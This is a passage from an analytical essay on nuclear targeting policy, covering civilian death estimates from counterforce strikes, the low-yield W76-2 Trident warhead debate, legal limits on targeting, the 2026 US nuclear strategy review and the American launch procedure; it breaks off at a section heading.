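When they applied the Pentagon's radiation assumption to an attack on the silos alone and left out cancer deaths, they got 4.9 million deaths, close to the Pentagon's 5.6 million for a similar attack. The similar results support the arithmetic. The disagreement was mainly about which targets to include and how vulnerable people are.

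Nearly all this work concerns attacks on the United States. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* (1988) also examined an American attack on Soviet strategic forces, and noted that the policy debate had largely left out the number of civilian deaths. In 1986, Daugherty and colleagues had expected an American strike on the Soviet Union to give similar results.

A more recent model gives lower figures. In Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, the Princeton researcher Sébastien Philippe describes simulations of an 800-kiloton warhead exploding at each of 450 American silos. His group ran the attack with the recorded weather for every day of 2021, whereas earlier studies used typical winds for a season or a month. Deaths ranged from 340,000 for an attack on 1 July to 4.6 million for one on 2 December, and averaged 1.4 million. Philippe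 also writes of "several million" deaths, which fits only the worse days. Without adequate shelter, he says, the number could be twice as high.

Most of the fall in estimated deaths since the 1970s is probably due to a smaller modelled attack. The lighter attack on silos that the Pentagon modelled in 1975 used about 1,160 megatons and killed about 4,800 people per megaton. Philippe's model uses 360 megatons and gives an average of about 3,900 deaths per megaton. The two models differ in burst height, shelter and population, so the figures may be close partly by coincidence, but they are not evidence that fallout has become much less deadly.

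Philippe's estimate of 1.4 million deaths averages about 3,100 per warhead. At that rate, the 15,000 to 25,000 deaths in Schlesinger's first answer would correspond to an attack on between five and eight silos, which would have left well over 1,000 American missiles untouched in 1974. This comparison is rough because fallout from neighbouring silos overlaps, but it suggests that a strike on military targets can kill fairly few people if it is very small. The number of weapons fired in a mistaken launch may therefore matter as much as the type of target.

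### The case for small, accurate weapons

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2016) accept that a major counterforce strike during the Cold War would have killed millions of civilians. They argue that accurate delivery has since made it possible to destroy nuclear forces with "virtually no radioactive fallout", and so with vastly fewer deaths. They have in mind arsenals such as those of China and North Korea, which were much smaller than the Soviet one.

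Nuclear weapons have become more accurate. *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021), by the political scientist Scott Sagan and the international lawyer Allen Weiner, gives an example. The missile that American submarines carried in 1960 had a 600-kiloton warhead and would have missed its target by more than 1.1 miles half the time. Sagan and Weiner report that the newest version of the B61 bomb lands within 100 feet of its target at least half the time. Its crew can reportedly set the yield as low as about 0.3 kilotons, or 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

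In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research published by International Security, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They add that improved accuracy lets attackers use low-yield weapons "in some cases".

Greater accuracy reduces fallout by permitting lower yields and making airbursts more practical. The Pentagon told the Senate in 1975 that airbursts at the best height would destroy silos about as well as surface bursts, but Drell and von Hippel noted that airbursts had to be placed more precisely. That was a good reason to choose surface bursts with the missiles of the 1970s, but it is a much weaker one now that missiles are more accurate.

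The height at which an airburst causes local fallout depends on its yield. Daugherty and colleagues assumed that a half-megaton airburst low enough to destroy a silo would still produce half as much local fallout as a surface burst, presumably because its fireball would reach the ground. A smaller explosion has a smaller fireball, so it can go off nearer the ground without drawing up soil.

If such a strike worked as intended, it could avoid most of the deaths estimated in the silo studies. Philippe's simulations count only deaths from fallout, so without local fallout almost nobody would die, apart from people living or working close to the silos. Lieber and Press therefore have a strong argument when a target is isolated, its location is known and a small airburst can destroy it.

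In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They are writing about deliberate strikes, in which an American president decides to disarm an enemy, and they do not propose automating anything. If a mistaken launch used only the kind of weapons they favour, far fewer people would probably die at first, but this comparison leaves out how the other country would respond.

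### How much a smaller yield helps

The area that suffers a given blast pressure grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Replacing a 100-kiloton weapon with a 5-kiloton one therefore cuts the yield twentyfold but the area only about 7.4-fold (20^(2/3)). If the attacker uses two 5-kiloton weapons and the areas they damage do not overlap, the total area falls only about 3.7-fold.

The amount of radioactive material in fallout depends instead on how much of a weapon's energy comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Large modern weapons typically get about half their energy from fission and the rest from fusion, while small ones may get nearly all of theirs from fission. The table assumes that fission supplies half the energy of the 100-kiloton weapon and all the energy of the 5-kiloton one.

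| Compared with one 100-kiloton weapon | One 5-kiloton weapon | Two 5-kiloton weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 5% | 10% |
| Area of a given level of blast damage | 14% | 27% |
| Radioactive fission products | 10% | 20% |

A lower yield reduces both kinds of harm, but by less than the yield figures suggest. Local fallout depends even more on burst height than on yield. A 5-kiloton ground burst could kill more people downwind than a 100-kiloton burst high in the air, although the larger weapon would do much more blast damage.

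The number of deaths also depends on how many people live inside the blast area and where they live. Cutting the area by a factor of seven might save nobody if the base is in an empty desert, but nearly everyone nearby if most of them live in one town a few miles away.

### Where small weapons fall short

The argument for small weapons is weakest for targets that are hardened, mobile or close to cities.

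A small warhead has to land very close to a hardened target, such as a silo or a buried command post, and wartime conditions may prevent that. Lieber and Press themselves say that jamming, air and missile defences, and bad weather can reduce accuracy. They give this as a reason for the United States not to rely on conventional bombs. A nuclear weapon leaves more margin for error because even the smallest American one explodes with the force of about 300 tons of TNT, compared with 3 to 5 tons for the largest conventional bomb.

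By the same reasoning, a 100-kiloton warhead leaves more margin for error than a 5-kiloton one. A planner who is worried about jamming or mainly wants to be sure of destroying the target has a reason to choose the larger yield or detonate the weapon at the surface. The low death tolls depend on planners choosing smaller yields and avoiding surface bursts.

Some of the most important targets are mobile. Lieber and Press say that nuclear weapons can make up for some uncertainty about a mobile missile's location because they destroy everything over a wider area. A very small weapon makes up for much less of it. Lieber and Press expect improved radar satellites, drones and ground sensors to make hiding harder, but they still describe finding mobile forces as a major challenge. Against such targets, an attacker would have to choose between using a large weapon, using several small ones, and risking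 a miss.

Airbursts prevent most local fallout, but not blast or fire. Daugherty and colleagues modelled an attack on 99 important American nuclear bases, ports, weapons stores and command posts, excluding missile silos, with a one-megaton airburst over each. More than 10 million people could die, because so many of the targets are in or near urban areas. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that the blast from one such warhead on a shipyard, submarine base or command centre in a populated area could kill 50,000 to 100,000 people.

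Lower yields would reduce these numbers a great deal, but some of the bases are difficult to attack with one small weapon. To catch bombers that had just taken off, an attacker would have to cover the sky around the runway, and Daugherty and colleagues assumed 15 warheads for each bomber base in their larger attack. The bombers might also have been moved, as they were during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States dispersed them to 40 civilian airports, many near major cities. A crisis, when a mistaken launch is most likely, could therefore bring military targets closer to civilians.

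If small warheads are less likely to destroy their targets, planners will want more of them. The 3.7-fold figure above shows how quickly adding weapons reduces the benefit. With about seven 5-kiloton weapons for each 100-kiloton one, the total blast area would be almost as large as before. Extra weapons may also add less than expected, because the first explosions can destroy or deflect warheads that arrive later. In an automated or hurried response, more warheads would also make the launch look more like an all-out attack.

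The number of targets can grow too. China is building three large silo fields near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) expect American plans to assign one or two warheads to each silo once the fields are in use. Such an attack could deliver lethal doses of radiation hundreds of kilometres away. Lieber and Press could still be right, since small airbursts would produce much less fallout than surface explosions. The outcome for civilians would therefore depend heavily on which weapons the planners had assigned, which the public cannot check.

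Small weapons can also cause serious fallout if they explode near the ground. Lisowski (2022) reports simulations of low-yield weapons on the Korean Peninsula in which the fallout might harm the country that used them or its troops. Even a battlefield war could be catastrophic in a densely populated region. Arkin, von Hippel and Levi (1982) found in *Limited Nuclear War in East and West Germany* that any use of nuclear weapons large enough to make a military difference in the two Germanies would kill many millions of people.

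### What the law counts as a military target

During the Cold War, the United States held that the 1977 treaty protecting civilians in war did not apply to nuclear weapons. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that all nuclear plans must be consistent with the law of armed conflict. It said the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects", and that its plans would seek to minimise harm to them. The Trump administration reaffirmed in 2018 that nuclear operations would follow this law.

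Three principles matter most, and Sagan and Weiner explain how each applies to nuclear weapons.

| Principle | What it requires | What it means for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attackers may aim only at military targets | A missile silo is a lawful target, but a residential district is not |
| Proportionality | The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain | Some strikes on lawful targets are still illegal |
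| Precaution | Attackers must take care to reduce harm to civilians | They must use a conventional weapon or the lowest-yield nuclear weapon possible |

The principle of distinction would permit attacks on many targets in urban areas, such as the command centre in the Pentagon. An oil refinery or a factory might also qualify if it supports the war effort. The principle of proportionality covers harm to people who live nearby, but it sets no fixed limit on deaths. A government can therefore promise to strike only military targets and still plan attacks that would kill millions.

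Calling a target military may do little to protect the people who live near it. In the 1986 study, Daugherty and colleagues modelled airbursts over the 99 nuclear targets and also over 101 factories that a Pentagon contractor had ranked as the most important for American military production. Almost as many people lived around the factories as around the centres of the 100 largest urban areas, and aiming at the factories instead of the city centres did not greatly reduce the number of deaths.

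Sagan and Weiner think proportionality can allow a strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons if the strike prevents or greatly reduces the damage those weapons would do to Americans and their allies. Suppose a strike on ten loaded silos would kill 50,000 foreign civilians but stop missiles that were about to kill five million people. A lawyer could reasonably approve it. If the missiles had already left, the strike would still kill 50,000 civilians without preventing any of the other deaths.

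Drell and von Hippel warned, as Odom did, that American warheads fired in retaliation might hit empty silos. After a real all-out attack, an automatic strike on silos could therefore kill people downwind for no military gain. Such a strike would make more sense if the enemy had held many missiles back, but sensors that counted incoming warheads might not show which silos were still loaded.

The principle of precaution comes closest to a legal limit on yield. On Sagan and Weiner's reading, a commander who could destroy a target with a conventional bomb or a 5-kiloton weapon may not use a 100-kiloton one. But the principle sets no maximum yield. If only a large weapon would destroy the target, precaution permits it, and the remaining test is whether the civilian deaths would be proportionate.

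They also argue that acting on several familiar ideas about deterrence would be illegal. A government may not target civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on its own civilians. They think the 2018 policy implied that such reprisals were possible, and the United States has disputed that this rule binds it. Planners also may not choose a military target because they want the civilian deaths around it to frighten the enemy. They argue that those deaths would no longer be collateral damage, so the strategy would be illegal.

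Lieber and Press recommended in April 2023 that the United States add population to its deterrence planning, according to Payne (2023), who opposes the idea. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) quotes two advocates, probably the same pair, who call for Washington to reconsider "its current prohibition on deliberately targeting enemy civilians" even for retaliation after a major attack. Their proposal shows that the ban was still policy then. The proposal is surprising from scholars who had argued that precise weapons could spare civilians, though one can believe both that a low-casualty strike is possible and that a threat to cities deters better.

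Other critics would stop targeting nuclear forces. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018) argue that plans to destroy an enemy's missiles encourage leaders to rush. They would reserve nuclear retaliation for the sources of a state's power and wealth, such as leadership sites, refineries, power plants, banks and transport networks. They would assign an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of these targets to conventional and cyber weapons.

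Their plan would halve the number of targets and remove the silo strikes that cause so much fallout. But many refineries, power plants and banks are in or near cities. Nuclear attacks on them could kill very large numbers of people, as the study of the 101 factories suggests, and some would be hard to justify under the principle of distinction. The plan might make a mistaken launch less likely but deadlier.

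Automating a nuclear response would mean making legal judgements in advance, which is difficult. Military lawyers at US Strategic Command already review every nuclear war plan and could review automated responses in the same way, but they would have to guess how much harm a strike would prevent without knowing what attack it was answering. If the warning was false, there would be no attack to stop, and the strike might provoke one.

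They would also have to guess the weather. In Philippe's simulations, the same attack on the silos killed more than 13 times as many people on the worst day of 2021 as on the best. A response that seemed proportionate with July winds might not be proportionate in December. American officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that someone who carried one out could go to jail for life. If the response were automated, no officer could refuse it at the moment of launch.

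## The low-yield Trident warhead and the risk that a small strike spreads

A small strike may kill few people directly, but the country it hits then has to decide how to respond. Strategists have debated the risk of escalation most fully over the W76-2, a low-yield warhead that the United States put on some of its submarine-launched missiles around the start of 2020. Supporters think it makes nuclear war less likely because it lets a president answer a limited attack with a limited strike. Critics think an opponent could mistake that strike for the start of an all-out attack.

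The debate is about a strike that a president orders deliberately, usually after Russia has used a nuclear weapon. Neither supporters nor critics discuss giving the warhead to an automated system, and some of their arguments apply less well to a mistaken launch.

### The warhead and its purpose

The first Trump administration proposed the W76-2 warhead in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy and the forces needed to carry it out. The W76-2 is a modified W76-1, which has a yield of about 100 kilotons and is carried on the Trident II missile. In the W76-1, a fission stage called the primary sets off a second, much more powerful stage. In the W76-2, only the primary explodes. The government has not published the W76-2's yield, but it is probably below 10 kilotons, and outside analysts often assume about five.

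Congress provided $65 million for the work, and the government announced the deployment in February 2020. Ford (2020), who then ran arms control policy at the State Department, introduced a paper in which his staff defended the decision. According to the paper, the United States would deploy only a small number of the warheads and would not increase its total stockpile.

The United States already had low-yield weapons. Narang (2018), in *The Discrimination Problem*, counted four types, all delivered by aircraft: three versions of the B61 bomb and a cruise missile. The administration worried about whether they would reach their targets. Aircraft have to get past Russian air defences or fire from outside them, and American crews do not normally keep the aircraft armed and ready. Some missile submarines are always at sea, and their missiles arrive within minutes and are very hard to stop.

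### The case for a proportionate reply

The supporters' main scenario is a war over the Baltic states. Russia attacks, NATO's conventional forces begin to push it back, and Russia explodes one or two small nuclear weapons to make NATO stop. Frank Miller, a retired official who advised the 2018 review, argued that Russian doctrine, new short-range missiles and military exercises all pointed to such a plan (*Addressing Fears About the Nuclear Posture Review and Limited Nuclear Use*, 2018). Narang doubted that Russia had a settled strategy of this kind.

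Supporters of the low-yield Trident warhead rely on Schlesinger's 1974 argument that a president needs an option between suicide and surrender. If Russian leaders thought the president had no such option, they would have a reason to try a small nuclear attack. A small warhead would make an American reply more believable, which supporters hope would deter the attack.

Ford's staff also rejected the idea of matching Russia's short-range weapons one for one, because that would take up to 2,000 weapons and would suggest that the United States would reply only on the battlefield, leaving Russian territory safe. Miller wrote that the choice of a Trident showed that the United States would strike targets important to Russia's leaders, away from the battlefield. The W76-2's low yield therefore does not limit which targets it could be used against. If Russia had used nuclear weapons only in Poland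 and the United States then used one in Russia, Moscow might not think the reply proportionate, however low its yield.

Ford's staff had a better argument about the number of weapons. If aircraft could get through only by first destroying or overwhelming Russia's air defences, the attack would be large and look large. A single missile that could be relied on to get through would keep the response small.

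The State Department paper concedes that nobody knows what would happen after the first nuclear explosion, but argues that a massive reply would be even less likely than a limited one to end the war. That is hard to dispute, but it supports having some small option, and the bombers already provided one, which is why the Union of Concerned Scientists called the W76-2 unnecessary. The case for the new warhead depends on how likely it is that the bombers would be destroyed, busy or too slow.

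### What an opponent could tell from one missile

Narang, a political scientist, gave the critics' argument its usual name, the "discrimination problem". Until 2018, he wrote, every American submarine missile carried several powerful warheads, so a Trident launch could mean only all-out nuclear war. Once some Tridents carried a single small warhead, an opponent that detected one could not know which kind was coming. It would have to assume the worst, because if it guessed wrong it could lose millions of people or most of its nuclear force. He doubted that the United States, if it detected an incoming Russian submarine missile, would wait to measure the explosion.

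Even the explosion might not show whether the missile carried a low-yield warhead. Narang pointed out that a low yield could also mean that the second stage of a large warhead had failed.

His opponents accept that no sensor can measure a warhead's yield in flight, but they disagree with him about what a government would conclude from the other information it had.

| Source of information | What it could show about a single Trident | What it would leave open |
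|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites | Where the missile came from and probably its type | How many warheads it carries and their yield |
| Radar | Where it is heading and, later, how many warheads separate from it | Their yield |
| Arms control inspections, while they lasted | How many warheads such missiles normally carry | Their yield |
| The course of the war so far | Whether a limited reply would make sense | Whether more missiles will follow |

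Long (2018), in *Discrimination Details Matter*, replied that the problem was decades old. Britain and the United States draw their Tridents from a shared pool, so sensors can't tell the two countries' missiles apart, and Britain has long had a low-yield warhead for some of its missiles. A Trident rising from the Atlantic could already have been carrying one small British warhead or several large American ones. The W76-2 therefore added little new ambiguity. The decades without a disaster are only weak evidence that this ambiguity is safe, since neither country has ever fired a nuclear-armed Trident at anyone.

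Long also corrected Narang's assumption that each missile carried eight warheads, with a combined yield of up to 3.6 megatons. Eight warheads on each of the 240 deployed American Tridents would have made 1,920. New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed the United States 1,550, including those on land-based missiles and bombers. Long concluded that each Trident almost certainly carried five warheads or fewer. Five of the largest type would still release about 2.3 megatons, enough to alarm a government inclined to assume the worst.

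Ford and Long both based another argument on New START. Russian inspectors could learn how many warheads each missile at a base carried and check one missile at random, so Moscow would know that some Tridents carried only one warhead. Long added that supporters of the low-yield warhead should favour keeping the inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, 2026). By Long's reasoning, the discrimination problem is now somewhat worse than when he wrote.

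The strongest replies concern Russia's incentives. Ford's staff argued that one missile, even with a full load of large warheads, could not destroy Russia's nuclear force, much of which is on mobile launchers. Russian leaders who saw a single missile would have no military need to fire before it landed. If they had just used a small nuclear weapon in the hope of keeping the war limited, launching everything would bring about the war they were trying to avoid. Miller added that American war plans had included strikes with a handful of missiles for more than 40 years, and that planners had designed these strikes to be as recognisable as possible to Russian warning systems.

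Narang had anticipated part of this, arguing that a government that distrusted its sensors might fear they had missed other missiles and fire its own weapons before losing them. Long answered that this could happen after any small strike, such as one with a single land-based missile. He was right that the danger is not unique to the W76-2, but that does not make small strikes any safer.

Public statements from Moscow are not reassuring. In a 2018 film interview that the American Security Project cites, Putin said he would order reciprocal strikes if Russia's warning systems detected an attack by nuclear-armed missiles. He may have had a large attack in mind, and he had an obvious interest in sounding resolute.

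On balance, the replies are persuasive for a war in which Russia has already used a nuclear weapon, but less so for a conflict with a country that has a small arsenal. Narang thought North Korea would certainly feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them, and that China might. One or two Tridents with several warheads each could do catastrophic damage to such a country, so the small number of missiles would give it little reassurance.

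The replies also work less well for a mistaken launch. Long contrasted a single Trident in the middle of a nuclear war with one that arrived "from the blue", which he said neither Britain nor the United States would ever contemplate. A mistaken launch could look exactly like one from the blue. If American sensors wrongly reported a few Russian missiles and the president answered with one W76-2, Russia's leaders could not interpret the Trident as a reply, because Russia had fired nothing. If Washington told them it was a limited response to their attack, they might take that for a pretext. In 1995, Russian officers worried that one missile could blind their radars before a larger attack, and they would have much better reason to worry in this case.

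A single missile would still leave Russia with most of its forces, so it would have time to ask questions. Russia would also find an American admission of error easier to believe with one missile in the air than with 400. So a cap on the response would probably help after a mistaken launch, but less than the arguments about deliberate strikes suggest.

Some critics also objected that firing one missile would reveal the submarine's position and put the rest of its missiles at risk. Miller replied that even if Russia located the launch point instantly and could hit it with a missile 20 minutes later, a submarine moving at 20 knots could be more than six miles away by then, anywhere in an area of about 137 square miles. After 30 minutes the area would be 314 square miles. Water weakens a nuclear explosion considerably, so he thought an attack would need dozens or even hundreds of warheads.

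### Whether a president would fire sooner

The other main objection is that the person deciding whether to fire may be more willing to use a weapon that seems less terrible. Inkstick's *Fallout Shelter Part II* discusses an article by Jeffrey Taylor whose title warns that answering Russian threats with low-yield weapons "may encourage limited nuclear war". In November 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley made the same point about a newer set of weapons, calling such weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*.

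Ford's staff denied that the United States wanted to make its own use of nuclear weapons easier, and said the aim was to make an opponent's decision harder. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the 2018 review's claim that low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold".

Supporters of the W76-2 cannot fully separate its deterrent effect from its effect on a president's willingness to fire. The warhead deters Russia better than a 100-kiloton one only if Russia thinks a president would be more willing to fire it. If Russia is right, a president would be more likely to fire in any crisis that did occur. Supporters can still consistently argue that nuclear war becomes less likely overall, because Russia would start fewer crises in which a president had to decide whether to fire.

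For deliberate strikes, the warhead's overall effect depends on whether it prevents more crises than it worsens. Deterrence helps less against mistaken launches, because an opponent does not decide to cause a false alarm. It could still reduce the number of tense periods in which officials are likely to believe one. But a president who would wait during a false alarm if only large options were available might use a small one.

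The opposite could also happen. A president who believed an attack was under way and felt obliged to respond might choose one small warhead over a hundred large ones. Nobody has enough evidence to say how often each would happen. The absence of nuclear use since 2020 doesn't settle the question, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in the 70 years before the W76-2 existed either.

### What war games can show

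No nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon against another, so the evidence about escalation comes mostly from games in which officials, officers or students play the leaders. Critics of limited nuclear war often mention Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game. Common Dreams presents it as showing that a small exchange can grow into a catastrophe.

Ford drew a different lesson from NATO's war games of the late 1970s and early 1980s. In his account, they helped to show that small weapons close to the front did little to deter an attack. Enemy troops could overrun them, and commanders might lose control of them. He therefore argued for putting low-yield warheads on submarines, far from the fighting. His finding concerns where to keep small weapons and how to control them, and does not establish whether a war would stay limited after someone fired one.

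War games have other weaknesses as evidence. The players know that nobody will die. The designers choose the scenario, the forces and the information each team receives, and any of these choices can make escalation more or less likely. Proud Prophet also involved a different opponent and larger arsenals, and it took place 35 years before the Pentagon proposed the W76-2.

A single game would be weak evidence even if it were perfectly realistic. Suppose one analyst thinks a small strike has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a wider war, and another thinks 90 per cent. A game that escalates is only 1.8 times as likely if the second analyst is right, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Five independent games that all escalated would be about 19 times as likely on the second view, which would be strong evidence, at least about how people behave in games. Researchers can now run many more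 games with AI models as players, but a model's choices are an even less direct guide to what a president would do.

Officials and critics both admit the resulting uncertainty. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told NBC News in August 2026 that there was "no guarantee" that even the smallest nuclear use would stay limited. The association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) repeats the remark. Ford's staff had said much the same six years earlier and counted the uncertainty as part of what deters an attack.

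### A worked example of expected deaths

An example with invented numbers shows how much the expected death toll depends on the chance of escalation. Suppose an unrestricted launch kills 5 million people directly and has a 90 per cent chance of starting a wider war that kills another 100 million. Suppose a launch limited to a small yield and a few isolated military targets kills 50,000 people directly and has a 50 per cent chance of starting the same war.

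The expected deaths are the direct deaths plus the chance of the wider war multiplied by its deaths:

- Unrestricted launch: 5 million + 0.9 × 100 million = 95 million
- Capped launch: 0.05 million + 0.5 × 100 million = about 50 million

The cap saves about 45 million expected lives per launch. Roughly 5 million of these come from a 99 per cent reduction in direct deaths, and roughly 40 million from the lower chance that the other side decides to widen the war.

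The benefit shrinks if the cap makes a launch more likely, and disappears if a capped launch is about 1.9 times as likely as an unrestricted one (95 million deaths divided by 50 million). For example, a 1 per cent chance of an unrestricted launch and a 1.9 per cent chance of a capped one would both mean about 950,000 expected deaths.

The result changes a great deal with the chance that a capped launch leads to the wider war. The table varies only that assumption.

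| Chance that a capped launch starts the wider war | Expected deaths per capped launch | How many times as likely a launch must become to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 4.7 |
| 50% | 50 million | 1.9 |
| 80% | 80 million | 1.2 |
| 90% | 90 million | 1.05 |

Miller and Ford would presumably choose a figure near the top of the table and add that deterrence makes a launch less likely. Narang's argument implies a figure in the bottom row, since he thought an opponent would have to treat a small strike like a large one. In that case, the cap would do more harm than good if a launch became only about 5 per cent more likely.

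The example assumes that the wider war would be equally deadly however it began. A war that started with one small warhead might spread more slowly and stop sooner, which would favour the cap.

### The 2026 nuclear strategy review

The argument has revived because the second Trump administration wants more weapons of this type, or at least more plans for using them. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he did not plan a new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon has instead been conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review", which will lead to new presidential guidance on using nuclear weapons.

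NBC News reported on 5 August that the review would put less weight on damage limitation and more on regional options. Damage limitation means being able to destroy or otherwise stop most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they reach the United States. It relies heavily on large counterforce strikes. Regional options would use shorter-range and usually smaller weapons in a war with China or Russia over an American ally or partner.

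Colby spoke the same day at a Strategic Command conference in Omaha. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, quotes him as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" that would not lead to "an inexorable spiral". He thought a president might refuse to use strategic weapons whose effects were far out of proportion to what the war was about. Miller and Ford reason the same way, and Colby had made a similar case before he took office, in the chapter *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*.

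Colby shares some of the critics' fears. In Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, he worries that leaders in a regional war would have very little time, and that one side could misread a move as preparation for a total attack. His remedy is to give the president more credible options. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, told reporters that a greater variety of launchers would create useful "ambiguity" about what the United States had in a region, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). That ambiguity may discourage an attack in peacetime, but during a war it could make the misreading Colby fears more likely.

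The reported change drew objections from opposite directions. Some Republicans in Congress want a larger strategic force, and an unnamed congressional aide told NBC that the study conflicted with Trump's own position. People who share this view think the United States can credibly threaten a small strike only if it would also win a larger exchange, because the opponent would then be afraid to retaliate. If they are right, giving up damage limitation would make small strikes more dangerous.

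Liang and Kimball take nearly the reverse position in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). They would welcome an end to damage limitation, because that policy gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. They oppose the additional regional options, which they think would make nuclear war more likely.

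Ending damage limitation could therefore also ease the pressure to launch on warning. But Russia and China would have to believe that the policy had changed, and Colby says the Pentagon will not publish the review. The weapons that could carry out a disarming strike would remain. Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense that the United States was unlikely to give up its ability to limit damage from either country, and was only postponing the problem of doing so against both at once.

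It is unclear whether the new options would be for replying to a nuclear attack or starting a nuclear exchange. Officials said the declared policy, which allows first use in extreme circumstances, would stay the same. In 2014 Colby predicted that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons if its conventional forces were losing, and in 2022 he recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes in a war over Taiwan. If the United States used nuclear weapons first, China could not interpret a single American missile as a reply to a Chinese nuclear attack, so Long's main reason for expecting restraint would no longer apply.

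Later in August Colby played down the reports. Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*, a Romanian news story about his press briefing, quotes him denying that the review would emphasize regional weapons more and saying that he expected no radical changes. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks in Omaha about adding options, though he may have meant that he wanted better plans for weapons the United States already has or is building. Besides the W76-2, these include the newest B61 bomb, an air-launched cruise missile and a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, due by 2032. Narang had considered a submarine-launched cruise missile less risky than the W76-2, because it flies differently from a Trident and carries only one warhead.

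Congress may go further than the Pentagon has. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended authorising two more regional weapons, according to *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (Liang, 2026). The law requires the administration to send Congress a summary of any new guidance 60 days before carrying it out.

On 24 November Markey and Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a classified briefing on the review and on any plans for new regional weapons. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that they want written answers by 15 December. They also asked whether the Pentagon believes a limited nuclear exchange could stay short of all-out war.

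## The American launch procedure and proposals to slow it down

A president would use the same procedure to choose any option in the Pentagon's war plans, and would have only minutes to do so during an attack. The procedure includes several checks that an order is genuine but very little review of whether it is wise or lawful. Most reform proposals would add such a review or give the president more time.

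### What each step checks

The warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command act first. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that in the two scariest false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the allowed three and were fired on the spot. If so, later crews had a reason to report quickly instead of checking again. Their work has also become harder because some newer missiles change direction in flight. According to Blair, officials alerted George W. Bush and Barack Obama several times to ambiguous threats as they unfolded, which never happened to a president during the Cold War.

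Officers then try to get about ten advisers, including the secretaries of defence and state, into an emergency conference with the president. Some advisers fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who join just listen unless the president asks for their views. The Pentagon's duty officer, who may be only a colonel, takes about a minute to describe the options and their consequences, mainly how many civilians each would kill, and recommends one.

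Once the president has chosen an option, the duty officer reads out a challenge, and the president answers it from a card of codes. The card proves the president's identity but cannot launch anything, because the military has always held the codes that make a launch order valid. The Pentagon's war room writes a message, about half as long as a tweet, containing those codes, the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It sends the message directly to the crews, who compare it with codes in their safes.

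The defence secretary has no formal part in the launch procedure. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 places the secretary between the president and the military commanders in the chain of command, but lets the president change that arrangement.

| Step | What it checks | Whether it tests wisdom or legality |
|---|---|---|
| Warning crews assess the data | Whether an attack is real | No, because nobody has given an order yet |
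| Advisers join the emergency conference | Nothing specific | They can object, but only if the president asks |
| The duty officer briefs the president | Nothing, but it supplies options and casualty estimates | Lawyers have reviewed the plans, but without knowing the circumstances |
| The president answers the challenge | The president's identity | No |
| The war room sends the order | Nothing further, but it adds the codes that crews will check | No |
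| Crews compare codes and act together | That the order is authentic and nobody is acting alone | No |

The crews follow the two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a critical step alone. On a submarine, two senior officers have to retrieve the firing key from a safe. On land, ten officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two "votes" are enough to launch, even if several officers refuse. The rule protects well against one officer who wants to start a war, but not against a bad order from the president, since every officer sees the same valid codes.

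Almost every nuclear-armed state claims to have some version of the two-person rule, according to War on the Rocks, and many give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff. In the United States, the rule applies only to people below the president.

Strategic Command measures how reliably crews respond. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes the measure as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out. A crew would score the same whether the order it obeyed was justified or disastrous.

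Officials have sometimes improvised their own checks. Blair reports that James Schlesinger, as defence secretary, told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Richard Nixon. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20* says that James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary, reportedly took steps to make sure he would know of any nuclear order. Such arrangements have no clear legal basis and work only if officers are willing to delay a valid order.

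American officers must refuse an illegal order, but the alternative posture review by Blair and colleagues calls it foolish to rely on their refusal. Crews know too little about the circumstances to judge whether an order is legal. A senior commander might know enough, but the order does not have to pass through one.

### What the main reforms would catch

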